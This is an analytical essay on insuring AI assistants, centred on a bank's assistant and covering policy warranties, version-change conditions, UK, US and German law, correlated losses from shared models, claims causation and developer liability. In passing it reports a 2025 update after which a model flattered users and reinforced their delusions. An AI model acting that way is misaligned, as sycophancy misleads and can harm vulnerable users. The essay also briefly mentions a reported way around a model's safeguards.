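A statement in the application becomes much riskier for the bank if the policy turns it into a lasting promise. David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, advises companies to ask for wording that limits the consequences to material misstatements made knowingly and rules out rescission of the whole policy. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* recommends dating statements about AI so that a later change doesn't make them look false. The bank could date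 any figure it repeats from the system card.

A condition precedent must be met before cover begins or before the insurer has to pay. Whether the bank can check it depends on small differences in wording. "The developer has published a failure rate of at most 0.1%" takes minutes to verify, but verifying "the model fails at most 0.1% of the time" would require extensive testing. A condition can also apply after a loss. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. The bank could comply if it had kept its logs.

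A continuing warranty is a promise that something will stay true throughout the policy period. The bank might promise to use only the model version named in the policy. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026), which examines insurers' own use of such models, warns that a provider can change how much computation a model uses for reasoning without changing the version customers see. The bank's assistant could then behave differently even though the bank had kept its promise.

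*Silent Updates* (2026) contains a checklist an insurer could use before writing a version warranty. It covers whether the model card gives the exact version tested, whether outsiders can match the deployed model to that evaluation, and whether the developer repeats the evaluation after an update. It also covers how many days' notice customers get before a version is withdrawn, and whether the old and new versions are available at the same time during the switch. If the developer gives a week's notice and allows no overlap, the bank can't responsibly promise to stay on one version for a year.

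A duty to notify changes avoids this problem because the bank only has to report what it knows. But it is hard to decide which changes count. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists even refreshed data and changes to the software around the model as changes that can invalidate earlier evidence. A bank that edited both its instructions and its documents every week would send the insurer more than 100 notices a year. The insurer would probably stop reading them, and the bank could lose a claim over a notice it forgot to send.

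A certificate is useful as a condition of cover only if it addresses the risk being insured. UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) state that certification to ISO 42001 does not guarantee the safety or performance of any specific AI system. An insurer that required this certificate would therefore still not know the assistant's error rate. AIUC, in its submission to the Financial Stability Board, recommends that an assessment name the system, the limits within which it operates and the changes that require a new assessment. An insurer could copy that list of changes into the policy.

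If the payout depends on measured performance, nobody has to prove fault. Armilla says it insured a performance warranty on the accuracy of a loan model from the company MKIII, and that lenders could rely on the warranty in their contracts. The bank's policy might pay $50,000 for every tenth of a percentage point by which a monthly error rate exceeded 1.5%, or $750,000 at 3%. Someone other than the bank would have to grade the answers, since the bank would receive more money if more answers were marked wrong. The payout could also differ from the bank's actual loss. If an outdated page misled 50,000 customers in one week and the monthly sample included few of them, the bank might receive almost nothing.

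A price adjustment never leaves a claim unpaid. Trout and colleagues propose giving companies time to repair faults between two rounds of audits, then raising the premium or refusing renewal for those that don't. Price is also the only one of the seven devices that can give the developer's result a small weight, because a poor result can raise the premium modestly, whereas a condition is either met or broken.

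### Breach of warranty in UK law

Until 2016, an insurer in the UK could permanently escape liability if the policyholder broke a warranty, which had to be "exactly complied with, whether material to the risk or not". The notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* explain that the Act kept this definition of a warranty but changed the consequences of breaking one.

Section 9 stops insurers from using a general declaration to turn everything in a business's application into a warranty. So the insurer can't convert the bank's statement about the system card into a promise that the figure is right. It can still include specific warranties in the policy, such as a separate promise from the bank about testing.

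Section 10, in the part of the Act headed *Warranties and other terms* (2016), suspends cover from the breach until the policyholder remedies it. Suppose the bank promises to test each new version before release, but releases one on 1 March and finishes the test on 1 April. Cover stops on 1 March and resumes on 1 April, because keeping the promise late generally counts as remedying the breach. The insurer also doesn't have to pay for losses after that date if they are attributable to something that happened during the gap. If the assistant misstated a charge on 15 March and the customer relied on that figure when she repaid her mortgage in May, the insurer would not have to pay.

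The bank can't remedy some breaches. If it promises to stay on one version and the developer retires that version, the bank can't go back. Section 10 excuses a breach if circumstances have changed so much that the warranty no longer applies, and the bank might argue that they had. No court has considered that argument for a retired AI model.

Section 11 covers breaches of terms that tend to reduce a particular kind of loss, or loss at a particular place or time. The insurer can't rely on such a breach if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred, in the circumstances in which it occurred. The official example is a flood in a house with the wrong window lock. Similarly, a bank that failed to test its refund tool could still claim for a misstated repayment charge. Section 11 can also apply to conditions precedent and exclusions, so an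 insurer can't avoid it just by relabelling a term.

The first judgment to discuss section 11 makes it less protective of policyholders than it looks. In *MOK Petro Energy v Argo* (2024), an oil trader had promised that a surveyor would inspect and certify the tanks and pipelines before loading. HFW's *Court gives pause for thought on issues of damage* reports that the inspection happened but no certificate appeared until March 2023. The judge asked whether complying with the whole term would have reduced the risk. Inspecting and certifying tanks plainly would, even though a missing certificate can't itself contaminate fuel. Kennedys' *Warranties work* describes the outcome as upholding the insurers' right to reject a claim over a merely technical breach.

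On this reasoning, a bank that tested its new version but never sent in the report could lose a claim because the report was missing. But the trader had already lost on other grounds, and HSF Kramer notes in *First case on section 11 Insurance Act 2015* that the remarks on section 11 were not part of the binding decision. A later court could disagree. Peck observes in *Breach of warranty by policyholder would preclude cover* that surprisingly few cases have tested policyholders' new rights since the Act took effect.

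The remedy can also depend on whether the policyholder misstates what it has done or breaks a promise about what it will do. McNally's *Breach of warranty and condition precedent means no liability for insurer* reports that in *Lonham v Scotbeef* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that clauses about the policyholder's future conduct were both warranties and conditions precedent. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Lonham v Scotbeef* stresses that the remedies for breaching such clauses can be very different from those for an unfair presentation of the risk. If the bank wrongly states that it has tested the current version, the insurer may still have to pay a reduced claim, but if the bank breaks a promise to test each new version, the insurer may owe nothing for losses during the breach.

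An insurer might also avoid section 11 by describing the insured system narrowly. The section doesn't apply to terms that define the risk as a whole, such as a rule that a vehicle is for private use only. The policy could insure "an assistant running model version X, without payment tools", and the insurer would then argue that an assistant with a different version or a refund tool was never insured. Mondaq's *OCBC v ArgoGlobal Underwriting*, on a 2025 Singapore case that applied the UK Act, notes that English courts had yet to interpret the phrase "risk as a whole". A court might well accept the insurer's argument for the refund tool, which changes what the assistant does, but the argument is weaker for a routine model update.

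Businesses can also agree to harsher terms than sections 10 and 11 provide, as long as the insurer makes the disadvantage clear and draws the customer's attention to it. They can't agree to give up section 9.

### US states and Germany

US states differ on how closely a breach of warranty must relate to the loss. Section 3106 of New York's Insurance Law lets an insurer rely on a breach only if it materially increased the risk. If the policy covers several kinds of loss, the breach affects cover only for the kind the warranty relates to. Nebraska is stricter with insurers, because the breach must exist at the time of the loss and contribute to it. California lets an insurer rescind if the policyholder violates a material warranty, and a policy can state that violating even an immaterial term will void it.

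Suppose the bank has promised to stay on one version of the model, and the developer replaces it with a version that makes fewer errors. In New York or Nebraska, the bank would have a good chance of keeping its cover. In California, the insurer could argue that the version was material and try to rescind the policy.

Under New York's standard fire policy, the insurer also doesn't pay for a loss that occurs while something within the policyholder's control or knowledge is increasing the hazard. A similar rule in an AI policy would apply to the refund tool, but not to a silent update that the bank never noticed. Liability policies don't usually contain such a rule, so an insurer would have to add one.

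Under sections 23 to 27 of Germany's Insurance Contract Act, a policyholder may not increase the risk, or let anyone else do so, without the insurer's consent. If the risk rises for reasons outside the policyholder's control, the policyholder must tell the insurer promptly after finding out. The insurer can then exclude the higher risk, charge its normal premium for it, or end the policy, usually with a month's notice. If the premium rises by more than 10%, the policyholder can cancel.

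A German insurer can refuse the whole claim only if the policyholder broke its duty intentionally. If the policyholder was grossly negligent, the insurer can reduce the payment according to how serious the fault was. If the negligence was ordinary, the insurer must pay in full. It also has to pay if the increase in risk neither caused the loss nor made it larger.

The German rules suit AI well because they treat a developer's silent update differently from a tool the bank added on purpose. But section 210 of the same Act lets the parties to large commercial policies agree different terms, and a bank would usually be big enough to qualify.

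### *Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health*

Columbia Casualty, a US cyber insurer, has already tried to make cover depend on continuing security practices. Its policyholder Cottage Health, a hospital group in California, had a data breach in 2013 that exposed about 32,500 patients' records. Columbia Casualty paid $4.125 million to settle the patients' lawsuit but reserved the right to recover the money, and sued Cottage Health for it in May 2015.

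The policy excluded losses from any failure to maintain the security controls that Cottage Health had described in its application. Columbia alleged that Cottage Health or its vendor had left the records unencrypted on a system open to the internet. It also alleged that Cottage Health had given false answers in the application, including about how quickly it installed security updates and how it checked its vendors.

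The court dismissed the suit in July 2015 because the policy required the two sides to try mediation first. Columbia sued again in 2016, but the dispute appears to have produced no published ruling on the exclusion, so the case doesn't establish whether such a condition is enforceable. It does show how an insurer can treat a description of the previous year's controls as a promise to keep them in place throughout the policy, and how a vendor's mistake can put the customer's cover at risk.

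A bank with a similar AI policy would be more exposed than Cottage Health was. A hospital can install security updates itself or tell its vendor to, but the bank can't tell the developer to restore an old model or repeat a test.

### Three changes at the bank

Suppose the developer withdraws its published failure rate in May because it had scored some of the answers wrongly. The bank's assistant still answers customers exactly as it did in April. The bank keeps its cover if the policy required only that the developer had published the result when cover began. If the policy required the result to remain published, the bank is in breach and can do nothing about it.

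In Germany, the withdrawal itself would probably not count as an increase of risk, because the assistant is no more dangerous than before. In the UK, the bank would argue that withdrawing a document can't cause a wrong answer, but after *MOK* the argument might not succeed. A price adjustment would be more sensible, because the insurer might ask for a higher premium but the bank would stay insured.

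**The developer replaces the model.** If the developer gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the bank's version, a warranty on that version would put the bank in breach on day 61, however careful it was. The bank could, however, meet a duty to notify the insurer and retest. Checking 5,000 answers would take two full-time employees about three weeks and one employee more than six, so a 30-day deadline is reasonable only if the bank assigns enough people. If the developer changes the model without notice, the bank can't notify the insurer until its own monitoring detects the change.

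**The bank adds the refund tool.** This change increases the risk the most, but a condition based on the developer's results would not cover it, because the developer's model and published results stay the same. A strict rule is fair here because the bank knows about the change and can delay it. If the bank connects the tool without telling the insurer and then pays the wrong customer, a clear policy term should defeat the claim in the UK, New York and Germany. If the claim is instead about a misstated charge, the bank could argue in all three that the tool had nothing to do with it. In the UK, that argument could fail if the policy had defined the insured system as one without payment tools.

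### An illustrative clause

Under the invented clause below, the bank qualifies for cover based on the developer's safety results and keeps it based on tests of the assistant. The bank's limit is $25 million.

> (1) Cover begins when the bank gives the insurer the developer's published results on factual errors and prompt injection for the model version in the schedule, with the number of trials behind each result. (2) If the developer corrects or withdraws a result, the bank will tell the insurer within 14 days of learning of it. The correction alone does not affect cover. (3) Within 30 days after it adopts a new model version, retrains the model or learns that the developer has changed it, the bank will test the assistant on 1,000 randomly chosen customer questions. Until it completes the test, the limit for wrong answers is $5 million. (4) The policy does not cover losses from a new tool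 that moves money until the bank has tested the tool and sent the insurer the results. (5) If a test finds more than 15 errors, the insurer may, with 30 days' notice, raise the premium or lower the limit for later wrong answers. (6) The insurer will not reduce a claim because of a breach that could not have made that loss more likely.

The bank would object that it could fail the test by bad luck. An assistant with a true error rate of 1.2%, below the 1.5% threshold, would still have about a 15% chance of making more than 15 errors in 1,000 questions. With three tests in a year, its chance of failing at least once would be about 40%. The insurer would object that an assistant with a true error rate of 1.8% would pass about 28% of the time. With 5,000 questions and the same threshold, the better assistant's chance of failing a single test would fall to about 2.5%, and the worse one's chance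 of passing to about 6%. At $50 an hour, checking the answers would cost $12,500 instead of $2,500, which both sides should accept for a $25 million policy.

The bank could also object that item 3 shrinks its cover just after a change, when it is most likely to need it. The insurer would reply that a new fault could easily cause a very large loss in 30 days, or about 82,000 conversations. Both are right, and they would have to negotiate a compromise, here the $5 million figure.

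The insurer's best objection is that the clause misses the most expensive failure in this example. If a repayment charge changes and the old page stays in the document store, no test is due, because the bank hasn't adopted a new version, retrained anything or added a tool. The assistant can then mislead 50,000 customers while the bank complies with every item. The insurer should require a weekly comparison of the assistant's answers with the bank's current charges. It should also require the bank to record the model version behind each answer, because under item 3 a bank that keeps no records may never "learn" of a change.

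Developers would object to item 1, because a small developer may lack the money for thousands of published trials. Its customers then couldn't get cover even if their own assistants tested well. More companies would choose the few large developers that publish the most, which would increase the insurer's accumulation risk. The insurer could avoid this by accepting a larger test of the assistant in place of the developer's results. Item 1 therefore adds little, since the insurer can do without the developer's results as long as it has the bank's.

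### How strict should the conditions be?

Strict conditions give the bank a clear incentive to test a refund tool before launch, because an untested tool has no cover. A general duty to take reasonable care is much easier to postpone. Strict conditions are also quick to check. An insurer needs only a few minutes to compare the version in the bank's logs with the version in the policy, while a large test takes weeks.

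Conditions on cover can also protect the insurer from a bad update to a shared model. Xu and colleagues show that an insurer can't remove this risk by selling more policies. If a faulty update has a 1% chance each year of raising the average loss per policy from $100,000 to $1 million, the standard deviation of that average never falls below about $90,000, however many companies the insurer covers. If cover stopped automatically whenever the developer replaced the model, the insurer would avoid most of this risk.

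But its customers would carry the risk instead, and hundreds of them could lose their cover on the same day through no fault of their own. A large bank could perhaps pay $25 million from its own funds, but a start-up with the same assistant might go bankrupt, leaving little or nothing for the customers it had misled.

Harsh consequences also discourage honesty. If reporting a new version suspends cover, the bank has a reason to report it late. If customers could lose their insurance when the developer withdraws a faulty result, they will press the developer to let the result stand.

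The insurer should therefore set strict conditions on what the bank knows and controls, such as the refund limit, the launch of new tools and the keeping of logs. The developer's results are not among these, and the bank's adaptations soon make them out of date, so they are more useful for deciding whether to offer cover and setting the first price. To limit its losses from a new model version, the insurer can lower the limit of cover until the bank has tested that version, as the illustrative clause does, and discount the premium while cover is reduced.

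## Who bears the loss when the fault lies in the developer's model?

If a faulty model update harms 1,000 insured companies, an insurer that has lowered each company's limit to $5 million could still owe $5 billion. It might try to exclude such losses, recover them from the developer or share them with others. To exclude or recover a loss, the insurer first has to show that the model caused it.

### One fault, many claims

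Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has sold 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. On average, it pays $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it pays more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If they all have the same cause, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. A premium of $15,000 per policy would bring in $15 million a year, which would cover independent losses in most years but only a small fraction of a $1 billion loss. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who says insurers can't afford a provider's mistake that causes "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

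Property insurers reduce this danger by spreading their policies across regions, because a hurricane in Florida doesn't damage houses in Oregon. Spreading policies this way doesn't protect insurers against a fault in a shared model. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports the broker's warning that one flaw could cause losses across industries and countries at the same time. Leung and colleagues add that model failures have no obvious measure of severity, comparable to a hurricane's wind speed, from which insurers could estimate total claims.

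The market may be even more concentrated than the earlier figure of 80% for three providers suggests. According to *2026* (Menlo Ventures, 2026), Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on access to models through programming interfaces, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, and other measures give different results. *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (方, 2026) reports data from the payments company Ramp, in which 43.5% of US businesses pay for Anthropic's products and 39.7% for OpenAI's. In a survey of 162 enterprises reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), 33% named OpenAI's platform as their main one for agents, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. Spending also understates how much businesses use open-source models, which receive 4% of the money in the Menlo figures but handle 19% of usage.

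Suppose the insurer's 1,000 policies were divided among providers in the same proportions as that spending, and each provider had a separate 1% chance of a fault that hit all its customers. A fault at the largest provider would then cost $550 million instead of $1 billion. The loss would still be 55 times the annual average.

An insurer should track model versions as well as providers, because a fault may affect only one version. In the Ramp data, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25% of the tokens businesses bought, and Anthropic's Fable 5 for 6%.

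Trout and colleagues give a mild example of a shared fault. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, and many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. OpenAI reversed the update a week later. They think the danger is reduced because each provider sells several families of models that fail in different ways, and because most companies that build applications keep a backup from another provider. But losses can also be correlated among companies that use different models. If a court ruled that banks must honour whatever their assistants tell customers, claims would rise at every insured bank.

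The same fault also won't cost every customer the same amount. If a model starts to overlook exceptions in contracts, a bank may misstate repayment charges, while a company that uses the model to write product descriptions may lose nothing. Customers' adaptations of the model make the developer's tests less useful to an underwriter, but they also reduce the chance that all of an insurer's customers will fail together.

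### Excluding faults in the underlying model

Trout and colleagues think the most workable approach today is to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations, outages and systemic defects. The deployer would still be covered for its own mistakes, such as bad instructions. They reason that no single deployer can control these correlated model losses and that insurers can't yet price them.

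One objection to this exclusion is that hallucination is among the main risks a deployer wants to insure. The policy would mainly cover the bank's own carelessness, such as leaving an outdated page in its document store, but not wrong answers that the model produces from correct documents.

The exclusion is also broader than the insurer needs. Most hallucinations cause scattered losses, which insurers can easily pool. In the earlier pricing example, the bank's misstatements had an expected cost of $88,000 a year, and another bank's misstatements would happen on different days and to different customers. Insurers need protection from a fault that affects many insured companies at once, so a narrower exclusion could apply only if the same model version caused similar losses at, say, 20 unrelated companies within 30 days. Some insurers already exclude large-scale outages at model providers,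 which is closer to this approach.

Trout and colleagues accept that the broad exclusion is easier to write than to apply. They expect it to move the uncertainty from the policy into the claims process if there are no good technical records.

### Finding the cause of a wrong answer

Suppose a customer asks whether she can repay her mortgage early, and the assistant tells her there is no charge. The charge is in fact $500. A claims adjuster, who investigates for the insurer, could look for the cause in five places, based on the checks that Trout and colleagues suggest:

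1. The logs, for the customer's exact question, the model version and the pages the assistant retrieved.
2. The bare model, meaning the developer's model without the bank's fine-tuning and instructions, to see whether it makes the same mistake.
3. The fine-tuning data, for false statements about charges.
4. The product documents and the search that selects them.
5. The bank's instructions, for anything that pushed the model to guess or to leave out a warning.

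Few claims are large enough to justify all this work, and an $800 claim certainly isn't. But 50,000 similar claims would be.

Some cases are easy, such as when the log records the assistant quoting an outdated page. If the bank kept no logs, the adjuster has little evidence except the bank's own account.

Now suppose the page was current, and the assistant overlooked an exception in the second paragraph. A few of the bank's training transcripts contain false assurances from employees, and the bank has told the assistant to be brief. The adjuster gives the correct page to both the bare model and the bank's assistant, and asks each the question 200 times with small changes in wording. The bare model gets it wrong 4 times and the assistant 9 times, but the difference could easily be luck. When each is asked 2,000 times, the bare model makes 40 errors and the assistant 90. The bank's adaptations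 have clearly raised the rate of this mistake, from 2% to 4.5%.

That still doesn't show what caused the answer this customer received. If the bare model would have made 40 of the 90 errors anyway, there is a 44% chance that her answer was one of them and a 56% chance that the adaptations caused it. A court that asked which cause was more likely would blame the bank. But with samples of this size, the bare model's share of the errors could be anywhere from about 31% to 64%, so either cause could be the more likely one. More attempts would narrow that range but couldn't show what caused this particular error.

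The result also depends on how the adjuster sets up the comparison. If the bank's instructions alone raised the error rate to 2.3% and its fine-tuning alone raised it to 2.4%, most of the increase would appear only when the two were combined, and nobody could divide it between them. The developer may also have retired the model version before the customer makes a claim. Studying the model's internal activity might help one day, but Trout and colleagues consider it impractical for now. Researchers disagree about how reliable the methods are, and developers would have to give investigators extensive access.

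When nobody can establish the cause of a loss, who pays may depend on how the policy is written. In both US and English law, the insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies. If the policy covers wrong answers but excludes those caused by the underlying model, the bank should win. If the policy covers only errors caused by the bank's own configuration, the bank has to prove that its configuration caused the error, and it should lose. When a loss has two effective causes and the policy excludes one of them, an English insurer normally doesn't have to pay, but California courts have made liability insurers pay where a covered cause contributed independently.

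The adjuster's best evidence of a model fault may come from comparing claims from different customers, much as AIUC could compare its test results. Such a fault is therefore easiest to prove when it affects many policyholders at once, which is another reason to limit the exclusion to those events.

### The developer's evaluations as evidence

The developer's results could give the adjuster a baseline. If the system card reported a 2% error rate on questions about exceptions in a document, that would support the adjuster's 40 errors in 2,000, and the card would still be available after the developer retired the model. If the new version scored worse than the old one, that would support a claim that the update was at fault. But system cards seldom report errors in such detail, and an average over thousands of other questions can't show why the model got one answer wrong.

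A poor result in the card can help either side. If the developer warned in the card that the model tends to overlook exceptions, the bank can cite the warning to argue that the fault lies in the model. The developer can reply that the bank knew about the weakness and used the model anyway.

A developer's report on a particular incident would usually be better evidence than its system card. Leung and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish such reports, although a developer that expects lawsuits has good reason to word them cautiously.

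### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a US government order caused every customer of two leading models to lose access on the same evening. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply.

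Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The letter didn't explain the government's security concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

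The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind, so underwriters had no past cases to price it from. They did have some warning, because a version of Leung and colleagues' paper dated 12 June lists a regulator's removal of a model from the market as a possible cause of simultaneous claims.

If the bank had built its assistant on Fable 5, its employees would have had to handle about 50,000 conversations themselves. At $6 each for their time, that would have cost roughly $300,000. Claude Opus 4.8 remained available, but the bank would have had to adapt and test it first. Few policies would clearly have covered the loss. The table compares their usual triggers with what happened in June.

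| Policy | Usual trigger | Would it have paid in June? |
|---|---|---|
| Professional liability | A client's claim over a mistake | Only if a client had sued, for example over a missed deadline |
| Property, with business interruption | Physical damage | No |
| Cyber, with cover for suppliers' outages | A security failure or unplanned outage that lasts longer than a set number of hours | Doubtful, because Anthropic shut the models down deliberately and many policies exclude government action |
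| AI performance cover | An error rate above an agreed threshold | Probably not, since a disabled model makes no errors |
| Political risk | Specified acts by a government | Possibly, but few banks would buy it for a software service |

Beazley's endorsement for voluntary shutdowns, released later in the year, would help only if it applied to a supplier's shutdown and treated compliance with an order as voluntary.

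Customers at least knew at once that the models had been withdrawn and could start looking for a replacement. A model that gave plausible wrong answers for the same 18 days could have cost them far more.

### Recovering the money from the developer

An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss, which is called subrogation. But it gets no better rights than the policyholder had, so the policyholder's contract with the developer binds the insurer too.

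CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap the company's total liability at what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. Anthropic and other developers have comparable terms. Suppose the bank pays the developer five cents a conversation, or $50,000 a year. After a $25 million loss, the bank and its insurer could recover at most $50,000, or 0.2% of the loss. They would also have to show that the developer had broken the contract, which is hard because these contracts typically contain no warranty of performance.

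OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to cover intellectual property claims against their customers. CSIS points out that these indemnities don't extend to injury, defamation, discrimination, fraud or regulatory penalties. A misstated repayment charge isn't an intellectual property claim, so they wouldn't cover that either.

Adapting the model can weaken even this protection. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 excluded infringement claims to the extent that they arose from a customer's fine-tuning or from combining the service with other software. Anthropic's commercial terms have contained similar exceptions for modifications and combinations. These exceptions don't cancel the whole indemnity, but the bank, which has both fine-tuned the model and combined it with other software, would have to argue that the infringing text came from the developer's model and not from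 its own changes. Because developers revise their terms, the bank should keep a dated copy of each version.

Courts don't always enforce liability caps. English law allows a court to reject an unreasonable cap in a company's standard terms, and German law rarely lets standard terms limit liability for gross negligence. US courts usually enforce caps between businesses.

Developers have a reasonable argument for these caps. The bank's expected loss from misstatements is $88,000 a year, more than it pays for the model. A developer that accepted this liability would have to nearly triple its price, and it doesn't control the bank's documents or refund limits. But the cap also applies when the fault lies in the model itself. Only the developer can repair such a fault, yet it would bear almost none of the customer's loss.

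According to CSIS, even large customers report accepting terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other kind of supplier, because there are so few developers to choose from. When negotiating, a modest request, such as a higher cap for losses after an unannounced model change, might have a better chance than a demand for full liability.

Removing the cap on a developer's liability wouldn't guarantee that the developer could pay if one fault affected many companies. A thousand claims of $1 million each would total $1 billion. OpenAI reportedly had $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in October 2025, so it would have to cover the rest itself.

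### Claims over misleading safety statements

A false statement in a system card could let the bank recover more than the cap. The bank would generally have to prove that the developer stated something untrue as fact, that the bank relied on it, and that this caused the loss. For fraud, the bank would also have to prove that the developer knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Some legal systems also allow claims for careless statements.

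In the earlier example, the card understated the failure rate tenfold. The bank has a serious case if the developer's own records showed the true rate and the bank's files show that it chose the model because of the published figure. Its case would be much weaker if the figure had been correct and the assistant had done worse after fine-tuning, because the developer made no statement about the assistant. A claim over unpublished results would also be difficult, unless leaving them out made the published ones misleading.

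The contract may say that the customer has not relied on any statement outside it. New York courts often enforce such a clause if it is specific enough. California law doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) the state's Supreme Court held that a cap on damages can't protect a company that wilfully injures another. The customer can't use SB 53, the California law that prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, because only the state's attorney general can seek its penalties.

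An insurer that wants to keep this option open should ask the bank to record which published results it used to choose the model. Without that record, the insurer may be unable to prove several years later that the bank relied on them.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't negligent, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. CSIS considers this a real change in the law but quotes law professor Andrea Bertolini's argument that the reform "leaves intact the substantive limitations" that made the old directive largely ineffective.

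One of those limitations would prevent the mortgage customer from using the directive to recover her $500, because it covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. The bank can't use it to recover a wrong refund either, because it compensates only individuals. The directive matters much more to the insurer of a health assistant that recommends a dangerous dose.

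An injured patient could claim against the company that built the health assistant. If a defect in the model had made the assistant defective, the patient could also claim against the model's developer. Each would then be liable to the patient for the full amount, and a contract between the company and the developer couldn't change that. If the company paid, it could seek a contribution from the developer under national law.

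The directive also treats a company as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Product safety rules may define which modifications are substantial. Where they set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Fine-tuning far below the AI Act's compute threshold could meet both conditions, because they concern risk, not the amount of compute.

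The company can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. It might manage this if it had only added a payment tool, but the proof would be much harder after fine-tuning, which can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. The developer has a similar defence if the defect came from the design of the product into which the company built the model. So both sides would still argue about the cause, as in an insurance claim.

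The patient would have more help with evidence than the bank's adjuster does. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. A developer might therefore have to produce unpublished test results. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

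EU countries have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, so the insurer has to check the law in each country where the product operates. In every country, the mortgage customer would have to rely on national rules about contracts and negligence. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people get compensation through such claims, but formally withdrew it in 2025. The revised directive doesn't apply in the UK. CSIS cites research that AI mostly doesn't count as a product there, which leaves injured people to prove negligence.

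### Sharing the loss

Insurers can also cover shared losses up to a sublimit, which is a lower limit for one kind of loss within a policy. If an insurer covers 550 customers of one provider, each with a $25 million limit, it could owe $13.75 billion. A sublimit of $2 million per customer for faults shared across the provider's customers would reduce this to $1.1 billion, and the bank would keep its full limit for unrelated errors.

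The insurer could instead cap its total payment for one event at $100 million and divide the money among the customers affected. If 550 companies lost $1 million each, each would receive about $182,000. This would protect the insurer, but no customer could know in advance how much its policy would pay. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the build-up of losses across policyholders, and expect sublimits and exclusions to appear well before any government scheme.

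Deployers can reduce the loss themselves by keeping a backup model from a second provider tested and ready. The bank could check 5,000 answers from a backup for about $12,500, plus the cost of fine-tuning it, which is small compared with the $300,000 that the June withdrawal might have cost. The backup doesn't help the bank while the first model's wrong answers go unnoticed.

Companies in one industry could form a mutual insurer. If 200 banks each contributed $250,000, their $50 million fund could easily pay for scattered errors. But if all 200 used the same model and a fault cost each of them $1 million, the fund would cover only a quarter of the loss. The banks would need reinsurance or a mix of models.

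Trout and colleagues favour a mutual insurer for leading developers. Its members could pay for safety research and press one another to be careful, as nuclear operators do. But with so few members, it couldn't spread a very large loss far without outside capital.

Some of that capital could come from catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn a high return but lose some or all of their money if a defined event, called the trigger, occurs. A trigger such as "the model is unavailable for 72 hours" would be easy to verify, and the June withdrawal would have met it. But the bond would also pay out for customers that had switched models within an hour, and it would pay nothing if a working model gave wrong answers. Leung and colleagues say AI insurance has no such bonds because it lacks an accepted trigger. Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover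 even in the more established cyber market.

For the largest losses, governments can provide a backstop. Under the US scheme for nuclear accidents, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, nuclear operators jointly pay about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both. CSIS recommends preparing a similar scheme for AI in stages, as data on losses improve. It prefers this design to the US terrorism scheme, which Trout and colleagues describe as a straight subsidy that has reportedly made policyholders less careful.

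However, a nuclear accident is easier to define than an AI failure. The US has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. Lawmakers would have to decide in advance which failures qualified, how large the combined losses had to be and who would certify them.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that concerns about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims. They are probably right about losses like the bank's. Even if 550 banks lost $25 million each, the total of $13.75 billion would be about the size of the two private layers in the nuclear scheme. A government backstop makes more sense for disasters that would exhaust private funds on that scale, such as an AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure.
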